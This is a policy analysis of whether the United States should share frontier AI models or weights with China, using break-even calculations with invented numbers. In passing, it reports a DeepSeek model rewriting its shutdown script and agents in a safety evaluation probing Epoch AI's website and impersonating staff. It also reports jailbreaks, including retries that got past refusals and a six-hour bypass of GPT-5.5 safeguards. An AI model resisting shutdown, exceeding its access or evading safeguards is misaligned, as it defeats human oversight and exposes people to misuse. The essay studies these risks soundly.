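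Tests of the models themselves give more direct evidence. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests AI for the American government, tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's most secure model. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models (NIST, 2025). Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek later released its V3.2 model, apparently without testing its safety first.

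CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the controls on chip exports, so it isn't a neutral judge. But The Cognitive Revolution notes that Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that has compared 47 frontier models, ranks developers in much the same order as FAR.AI, which tests how easily safeguards break. FAR.AI found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic are the hardest to misuse, those from Google and xAI are easier, and Chinese models are easier still.

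Chinese evaluators also report bad news. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating, and by August its risk indices had risen severalfold. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has run its own safety benchmark since April 2024, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* praises it for regular updates. China therefore has people who could check a shared model if the government let them.

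### American developers' safety is unproven too

Sharing a model would also spread any faults its American developers had missed. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research.

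In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend. In an October review, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that the company withheld from the public version.

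This matters for sharing because the limited capability of current models protects every holder, and that protection will disappear as models improve. If Anthropic can't show that it could control a much more capable model, it has no proven method of control to share along with that model.

AI agents have also caused trouble outside their tests. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, agents in an October 2026 safety evaluation looked for ways into Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They did not reach any private data. American safeguards can also fail against people. In April, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a general way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI says it has dealt with the problem.

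Competition seems to be making American companies less cautious. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Some now make pausing depend on what their competitors do.

Outsiders know about many American failures because American companies let them investigate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside those companies might start operating outside their control. No Chinese company took part. The small number of reported Chinese accidents is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

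### Safeguards after the weights change hands

The better safeguards on American models would offer little protection once China had the weights, because China could remove them. Even safeguards left in place may do little. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, occasionally refused a hacking task, but retrying a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

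A developer's guardrails can also restrain a model's own misbehaviour. In a Concordia AI test in late 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

China could install its own guardrails, and would have good reason to if it wanted to rely on the system, but a thief who wanted to build a weapon would not install any. Losing the original safeguards therefore adds more to the danger of the system spreading further than to the danger from the Chinese state itself.

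### Copying and theft

Chinese developers already copy some American capabilities by distillation. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale, and the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were possible, as Lawfare reported. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is openly hostile to Chinese AI, and its report compares Chinese models to the Huawei telecoms equipment that Washington spent billions removing from American networks.

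If the committee is right, sharing may add less danger than it seems to, because China is already getting part of what it would receive. But distillation doesn't copy everything equally well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares how far Kimi K3, Moonshot's best model, and American models can get in turning known flaws into attacks. The test uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained the most serious kind of control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

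The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense, because a copier learns from a model's answers, and safeguards keep much of the model's hacking skill out of those answers. The two institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for this test. A holder of the weights could do the same, so sharing weights could give the recipient the hacking skill that distillation seems not to have transferred.

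Much less is known about how well Chinese companies would guard American weights. None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators specifically covers preventing theft of weights. A company that publishes its own models has had little reason to learn how to protect them from theft, so China would probably have to build much of the necessary security before receiving any American weights.

### Would China publish a shared model?

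Critics of sharing have good reason to worry about Chinese developers' habit of publishing weights. Moonshot promised to publicly release even Kimi K3, which Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places at the forefront of global AI. The House committee describes open publication as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) agree that government support has played a substantial part, but see no guarantee that this support will continue.

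Beijing may be reconsidering open weights. According to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and one option was to bar public release. China later drafted export controls on AI, though Concordia AI says they do not mean the end of open weights. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Jamestown Foundation says the government may set stricter rules for riskier models.

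DeepSeek adopted a policy of this kind on 3 December. It compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones, and does so separately for hacking, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the model is weaker than the strongest open one, DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary checks.
- If it matches or beats the strongest open model but not the closed frontier, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its guardrails and get approval from an ethics committee.
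- If it reaches the closed frontier in any of the four areas, DeepSeek may publish it only with written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the company's red lines, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains.

Under these rules, DeepSeek would find it hard to justify publishing a model as good at hacking as the best American ones. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and the committee's members come from the company's own teams, with outsiders invited only when necessary. The lowest tier also depends on what other companies have published. If one of them published a more dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish anything weaker after ordinary checks.

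The policy also might not cover a shared American model, because it classifies models that DeepSeek has developed itself, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). A sharing agreement would need its own ban on publication. Beijing would probably want to comply, since publishing the model would lose China its advantage over other countries. Lawfare also expects neither government to be happy once everyone can download a powerful hacking tool.

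China seems unlikely to publish the shared model deliberately. It is more likely that Chinese companies would train their own models on the shared model's answers, which is called distillation, and then publish those models. The United States can try to detect distillation through an American company's website, but it couldn't see what happened on Chinese computers. To prevent their publication, an agreement would have to cover distilled models as well as the shared model itself.

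### How much sooner would China have the capability?

If China would eventually have reached the same capabilities on its own, sharing only gives it them sooner. Estimates of how much sooner depend on what people measure.

| Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023, on Epoch AI's general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
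| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's own choice of tests | About 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, on UK AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |

The disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how easily a developer can overrate its own model. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, whose answers DeepSeek could not have trained its model on. To combine the results, CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, choosing the values that best fitted all the results. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then drew a trend line for each country and measured the gap between the lines in months.

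Trend lines are a sensible choice because new models arrive at irregular intervals. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it makes the delay look too short or too long.

Claims that the two countries are almost level usually rest on easier comparisons. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of just 2.7%, taken from Stanford University's annual AI report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists chess-style ratings based on people's votes, with Anthropic at 1,503 points in March and Alibaba at 1,449. If the ratings work as they do in chess, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. This small advantage in conversation is weak evidence of who can hack a bank.

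The delay can also be longer than average for the most dangerous skills. Lawfare puts Kimi K3 about six months behind overall, but the model never gained the most serious kind of control in the browser test, which suggests it could take longer to match American models at that skill. UK AISI likewise warns that its figure of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking skill it saw in April 2026. An analyst should therefore use the delay for the particular skill at issue, if anyone has measured it.

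An AI capability quickly gets cheaper once someone has reached it. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 13 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At these rates, work that costs $1,000 when a capability first appears would cost about $220 to $390 seven months later.

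The cost can fall even more steeply for particular tasks. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Refusing to share can therefore delay China and everyone else, but probably can't stop them for long.

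### Why the first months are the most dangerous

Dangerous capabilities spread anyway, but delaying China's access to one by seven months can still be valuable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an adaptation buffer. It is the time between when frontier developers show what AI can do and when people with bad intentions can do it too. During that time, defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

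Toner notes that the frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, while any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. She compares the falling cost to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. A permanent ban on the spread of AI that terrorists could misuse would become more intrusive and less effective over time. She would rather delay the spread a little and use the time well.

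A simple calculation shows how sharing affects the buffer. Suppose a new model can attack every important computer system, and defenders repair them at a steady rate until all are safe after T months. If a rival gets the capability after L months, its total opportunity to attack is (T − L)² ÷ (2T), where one unit is a month in which it could attack every system.

| Time defenders need | Opportunity if the rival gets the capability at once | Opportunity if it waits seven months | Reduction from waiting |
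|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 5.0 | 0.45 | 91% |
| 40 months | 20.0 | 13.6 | 32% |

If defenders can finish repairs in 10 months, sharing at once gives the rival about 11 times as much opportunity to attack as letting it catch up by itself, which would take seven months. If they need 40 months, sharing raises that opportunity by only about half, because a seven-month delay covers little of the repair period, though the added danger is larger in absolute terms. These figures assume that defenders use the time to make repairs. If nobody repairs anything, sharing gives the rival seven more months in which to attack.

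### Hacking

The buffer is most useful against hacking, because software can often be fixed within weeks or months. UK AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. That period is getting shorter, and in 2025 open models were six to ten months behind on the institute's hacking tests.

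Kimi K3 has already completed a simulated attack on a company network in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful American models succeeded in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so the result applies only to small and poorly protected organisations.

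Sharing a stronger model with China would expose American systems earlier, but China could also use it to repair its own. An estimate of the total danger should therefore include China's gain in safety as well as America's loss, even if the exchange may be a poor one for Washington. If the model leaked, criminals would get it before either country had finished its repairs, and weakly defended systems everywhere would be at risk.

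### Biological weapons

Biological defences take much longer to build. Toner suggests checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and other protective equipment, watching for new outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Some of these could start within months, but others would take years. A seven-month delay would therefore remove only part of the danger, as in the second row of the table.

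Toner also thinks the buffer for this danger has already begun. She cites OpenAI's assessment that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6%, according to a CNAS report that the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published in translation. Anyone can download R1, so refusing to share wouldn't make that knowledge unavailable. However, making a weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as the knowledge the test measures.

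A government that wanted a biological weapon could hire its own scientists, so a shared model would probably help it less than it would help a small group without expertise. The added biological danger therefore depends mostly on whether the model leaks. A theft in the first months would be especially serious because few defences would be ready.

### Loss of control

Toner does not apply her argument to loss of control. People have long experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. A hospital can patch its computers against hackers, but no similar fix would protect it from a runaway system smarter than any of its defenders.

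This danger also depends less on whether the model spreads further, because even a careful government that never leaked it could lose control of it. The Chinese companies' failing grades for existential safety are therefore more worrying here than their habit of publishing weights, and the American companies' grades of D+ or below are not very reassuring either. If the shared model could do AI research, the recipient could also use it to build a successor that nobody in the United States had tested.

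A shortage of chips might slow that down. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Horinger is one site, and China could give a research project priority over its other uses of AI.

Waiting to share a model reduces the risk of losing control of it only if someone uses the time to learn how to control it. The United States could run a new model under close supervision for several months, record how it misbehaved, and then share the model along with what the developers had learned. China would get an older but better-understood model. The delay would be wasted if American companies spent it building the next model, as competition now encourages them to do.

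## Weighing the two effects

Comparing the risks of war, accidents and misuse requires a common scale. A simple one is the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people between the day the leader shares a system and the day the rival would have matched it alone.

### A break-even test

On that scale, sharing lowers the total risk if

W + A > h × L + S

- W is the fall in the chance of war because the rival is less afraid.
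- A is the fall in the chance of an accident caused by racing. It is negative if sharing makes the race more dangerous, as a smaller gap sometimes does.
- h is the yearly chance that the recipient causes a catastrophe with the shared system, by misusing it or losing control of it, over and above the danger from its own weaker systems.
- L is the number of years by which sharing brings the capability forward.
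- S is the added chance that the system spreads to someone else who causes a catastrophe with it.

The table applies the test to three things the United States might share with China. The numbers are made up and are given as chances per 10,000, and the lag is seven months.

| | Hosted access to a defensive tool | Weights of a current frontier model | Weights of a system thought to give a decisive advantage |
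|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in war risk (W) | 2 | 5 | 300 |
| Fall in race-accident risk (A) | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Yearly hazard of the new holder (h) | 2 | 20 | 400 |
| Hazard over seven months (h × L) | 1.2 | 11.7 | 233 |
| Risk of onward spread (S) | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Gain minus cost | +0.8 | −9.7 | +67 |

The defensive tool finds and repairs flaws in a customer's own software. It passes the test because it adds little danger, even though it reassures China very little. If Chinese leaders used it but stayed just as afraid because the Americans could see what it found, W would be zero and the tool would fail the test.

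The current model clearly fails. To pass, it would need a yearly hazard of about 3 in 10,000 instead of 20 in 10,000, or a fall in war risk of almost 15 instead of 5.

The decisive system passes narrowly. It would fail if W were below 233, if the yearly hazard were above 5.1% instead of 4%, or if S were above 167. Nobody can estimate these values precisely enough to rule out failure.

### Are the numbers plausible?

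Published forecasts give a rough check on W. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a survey on the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts. Spread over about twenty years, those answers imply a chance in any seven-month period of roughly 15 in 10,000 for the experts and 3 in 10,000 for the superforecasters.

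Sharing a current model's weights would therefore be justified only if it prevented nearly all the nuclear war that the experts expect, from every cause. If the superforecasters are right, even the 5 in the table is too high. The 300 for a decisive system is twenty times the experts' figure, so it makes sense only in a future crisis in which China believes American domination is close.

Many of the wars that people fear would also have little to do with AI. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners expected a world war within ten years. This is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one. If all of them had put the chance at 45%, the share would have been zero. Of those who expected a war, 43% thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Seas.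 Sharing a model would not settle who governs Taiwan, and it might make China more confident that it could take the island. In that case W could be negative.

For S, the best available figures concern biology. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus with AI's help. Even with that capability, it fell to 0.4% if frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA checked their customers and orders.

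Those protections therefore lower the annual risk by about 0.85 percentage points. If sharing created a 10% chance of a leak that removed all of them for seven months, S would be 0.1 × 0.85% × 7/12, or about 5 in 10,000. That is probably too high for biology alone, because DNA suppliers could keep checking orders after a leak and many such epidemics would kill far fewer than ten million people. But the estimate leaves out hacking and every other kind of misuse.

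No published forecast seems to estimate h, the yearly danger from one more holder. Estimates of AI catastrophe usually cover the whole future of the technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. Neither figure shows how much of the danger would come from China having a model seven months early.

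### A short lag shrinks the cost and the gain

Once China catches up by itself, it no longer needs a shared model to feel safe. The gain from sharing therefore lasts about as long as the added hazard. If w and a are the yearly falls in war risk and race-accident risk, the test becomes

(w + a − h) × L > S

If onward spread were no danger, the length of the lag would affect how much was at stake but not whether to share. Sharing would be right whenever w + a was greater than h. Sharing the current model would therefore be wrong at any lag, because its yearly hazard of 20 exceeds its yearly gain of 12.

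For the decisive system, w + a is about 6.9% and h is 4%. If S stays at 1%, sharing passes only when the lag is longer than about four months. With a very short lag, the United States would accept a risk of theft to end a fear that would soon end anyway. A lag of 14 months would raise the net gain from 67 to 233 in 10,000.

This assumes that a lead of a few months does harm only in proportion to its length. If AI improved itself fast enough for a three-month lead to bring world domination, a short lead would be as frightening as a long one, and W would not shrink. An analyst who expects such rapid self-improvement therefore has more reason to share when the lead is small than one who expects steady progress.

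### A published version of the test

The nearest published calculation, in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), covers public release of a model. It compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. In the paper's main example, well-resourced adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, publication has raised the defenders' chance of having the capability by 50 percentage points and the adversaries' by 39.

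Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding then takes nothing away from that state but still deprives defenders of a tool, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others. By the same reasoning, if China already has an equivalent model, sharing one adds almost no hazard but also does very little to reassure China.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, and each of the four policies was best in some of them. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of the combinations. Narrowing the range of values for each input reduced that share to 7.7%, and widening the ranges raised it to 32.3%. These shares are not probabilities, but they show that an analyst can change the apparent balance of a question like this just by choosing which values to call plausible. Stating which input values change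 the answer is therefore more useful than giving a single verdict.

### The value of waiting

Passing the test is not enough to justify an irreversible act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies a standard result about business investment to AI. When a cost is irreversible and the return is uncertain, a company should generally require more than a positive expected profit before committing, because it may learn something important by waiting.

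The gain of 67 for the decisive system could be an average of two possibilities. For example, there might be a 60% chance that China would handle the system carefully, in which case sharing lowers the total risk by 200 in 10,000, and a 40% chance that it would be careless, in which case sharing raises the risk by 133. The expected gain from sharing at once is then 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 133, or about 67. A leader that could first find out how China would handle the system would share only if China would be careful, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 200, or 120.

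The fear and the race continue while the leader waits. If the benefit of sharing builds up evenly over the seven months, waiting is still better as long as the answer arrives within about three months. That limit drops to about six weeks if the leader's way of finding out is right only 80% of the time.

Defenders can also use the delay. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a chosen defender finishes putting a model to use before an adversary gets it. If defenders take about five months on average and China would take seven on average to match the model, that chance is 39% if the United States waits three months before sharing and 52% if it waits six. It rises only to 59% if the United States never shares, so most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first six months.

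Waiting isn't always the cautious choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that delay preserves an option only if the decision-maker is sure to have the choice later and can limit the losses in the meantime. A leader can't count on either if its rival may attack first. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same tension in climate policy, where delay also does permanent damage. Waiting can be best if knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if knowledge improves slowly and a tipping point may be near. For AI, a leader should wait if it is quickly learning how to control the system and the rival is calm, but it has less reason to wait if its research has stalled and the rival is preparing for war.

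A small trial is often better than either waiting or committing. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models companies as releasing AI in a similar way, with quiet periods, bursts of reversible changes, and occasional larger steps that are harder to undo. But a trial has to test what is uncertain. Hosted access would show how Chinese users behave but not how well China would guard a set of weights. Giving China the weights of an older model, under a ban on publishing them, would test that better, although it could not distinguish good security from an undetected theft.

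### When estimates are wrong together

If experts all make the same mistake, asking more of them helps less than it seems to. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a difficult test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Averaging ten experts' estimates reduces the typical error to about 32% of a single expert's if their errors are independent, but only to about 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two reasons to expect shared errors in surveys about AI: respondents may be unusually optimistic about the field, and the wording of a question can change the result enormously. Two ways of asking when AI will be able to do human work produced median answers more than 69 years apart.

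*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups did about equally well. Past accuracy therefore gives an analyst little help in choosing between estimates of 5% and 1% for nuclear war.

Some shared errors don't change the test's result. If AI turns out to be twice as dangerous as everyone thought in every respect, W, A, h and S all double and the answer stays the same. The errors that matter affect only one side of the comparison. For example, if Chinese officials exaggerated their fear of Mythos to gain an advantage before a summit, an analyst who believed them would overestimate W but not the hazard, and sharing would look better than it is.

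### Catastrophes of different sizes

The test treats every catastrophe above the threshold as equally bad, and writers on risk set very different thresholds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "catastrophic" only for events about as bad as 100 million deaths. The experts in a study described by MIT Sloan applied it to anything worse than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause such an outcome if current trends continued. Because a single very expensive cyber-attack would meet that definition, a 10% chance of catastrophe could be less serious than a 5% chance of a nuclear war with ten million deaths.

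Accounting for severity can reverse the result for the decisive system. If three quarters of the new holder's hazard comes from losing control of the system and one quarter from China deliberately using it to attack another state, the net effects per 10,000 over seven months are as follows.

| Kind of catastrophe | Effect of sharing on the risk |
|---|---|
| War and deliberate attack by a state | Falls by 242 |
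| Misuse by others after onward spread | Rises by 100 |
| Loss of control | Rises by 75 |

If all three are equally bad, sharing reduces the total by 67. But sharing does more harm than good if a loss of control is more than about 1.9 times as bad as each of the others. Someone who thinks a loss of control would probably end the human species, but that most people would survive a war, will put the ratio far above 1.9.

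Some dangers don't fit in the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two slow ones: a series of AI disruptions that weakens society until it collapses, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their owners want. Sharing could speed up both by spreading AI faster, or slow them down by reducing the pressure to rely on AI. They also point out that these dangers rest on different assumptions from war and loss of control, so rejecting one danger gives little reason to reject the others.

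### Comparing sharing with the best alternative

The test so far compares sharing with doing nothing. A leader should instead compare sharing with its best alternative. If a crisis channel and some believable promises of restraint would cut the risk of war by 100 in 10,000 without adding a new holder, they would beat the net gain of 67 from sharing the decisive system. They would also leave less fear for sharing to remove. If W fell from 300 to 200 as a result, sharing would fail the test.

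The nuclear survey offers some support for starting with communication. Its respondents thought a crisis communication system among several countries was the most promising way to reduce the risk. They considered promising not to use nuclear weapons first, or ending the American president's sole authority to launch them, less important. Limits on a president's power to order a first strike, which Patell and Guest suggest for AI weapons, may therefore achieve less than a good hotline.

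Barnett and Scher compare four broader futures by their own judgement.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt to dangerous AI work | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

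None of these involves sharing frontier models with a rival. In the second row, a closely guarded American project keeps AI away from terrorists but has a high risk of war, which sharing is meant to reduce.

Barnett and Scher favour the halt, which they admit is difficult to achieve. If a working halt would lower the total risk by 300 in 10,000, trying for one would beat a net gain of 67 in 10,000 from sharing only if the attempt had more than a 22% chance of success. This assumes that a failed attempt would do no damage.

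### Where analysts come out

People who disagree about sharing often fear different catastrophes. Those who worry most about war between great powers have the best reason to share. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the only downside of peace on AI is "giving up a shot at ruling the world." They therefore treat h and S in the test as close to zero, which is easier to defend for a joint laboratory than for a transfer of weights.

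But people who fear war don't always support sharing. Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely, which implies a small W. Patell and Guest take the danger seriously but study promises of restraint, and treat a deliberate balance of AI capability as a separate option. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with the other options.

An analyst whose main worry is misuse by small groups will look mostly at S. This explains how Hendrycks and colleagues can accept several states having dangerous models but oppose publishing them. Such an analyst might share with a government that guards its models well, but not with one that guards them poorly, however frightened that government was. The recipient's allies matter too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines whether smaller wars increase the harm from terrorism and from loss of control over AI. If they do,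 a recipient that passed the model to a friendly state at war would add to the danger.

People who worry about loss of control usually favour sharing safety methods but not capability. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so every state has a reason to spread solutions. They call this the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because if just one state finds a good method and shares it, the others will probably adopt it. Barnett and Scher would go further and stop the dangerous work. Someone with this worry could still favour a joint laboratory if it actually replaced the race. In the example above, sharing would have to lower the race-accident risk by more than 175 in 10,000, instead of 100, to offset the added risk that China would lose control.

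People who fear domination by one state disagree most, because they fear different states. As Rendall and colleagues describe his argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay far enough ahead that it can use part of its lead to work on safety and then set the terms of an international agreement. They object that he assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down. NIPP thinks China benefits whenever others slow down while it tries to speed up. On this view, almost any bargain looks like a gain for China. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing* (Cankaya and Krys, 2024) replies directly to Aschenbrenner and argues instead for sharing both the power and the benefits of AI between countries.

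People can disagree about sharing because they disagree about how bad Chinese domination would be compared with American domination. In a last invented example, the chance of lasting American domination is 8% without sharing and 1% with it, while the chance of lasting Chinese domination is 2% without sharing and 3% with it. Sharing cuts the total chance of domination from 10% to 4%, but raises the chance of Chinese domination by half. If Chinese domination is k times as bad as American domination, sharing is better when 8 + 2k is greater than 1 + 3k, which means when k is less than 7. An analyst in a third country may think the two are about equally bad and favour sharing, while many in Washington would put k well above 7.

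Patell and Guest answer a similar objection to restraint, that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They reply that restraint is meant to protect Americans from a terrible war, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. The same reply applies to sharing if the fall in war risk is worth more to Americans than the lead they would give up. It doesn't address the concern that China would use its new equality to get ahead.
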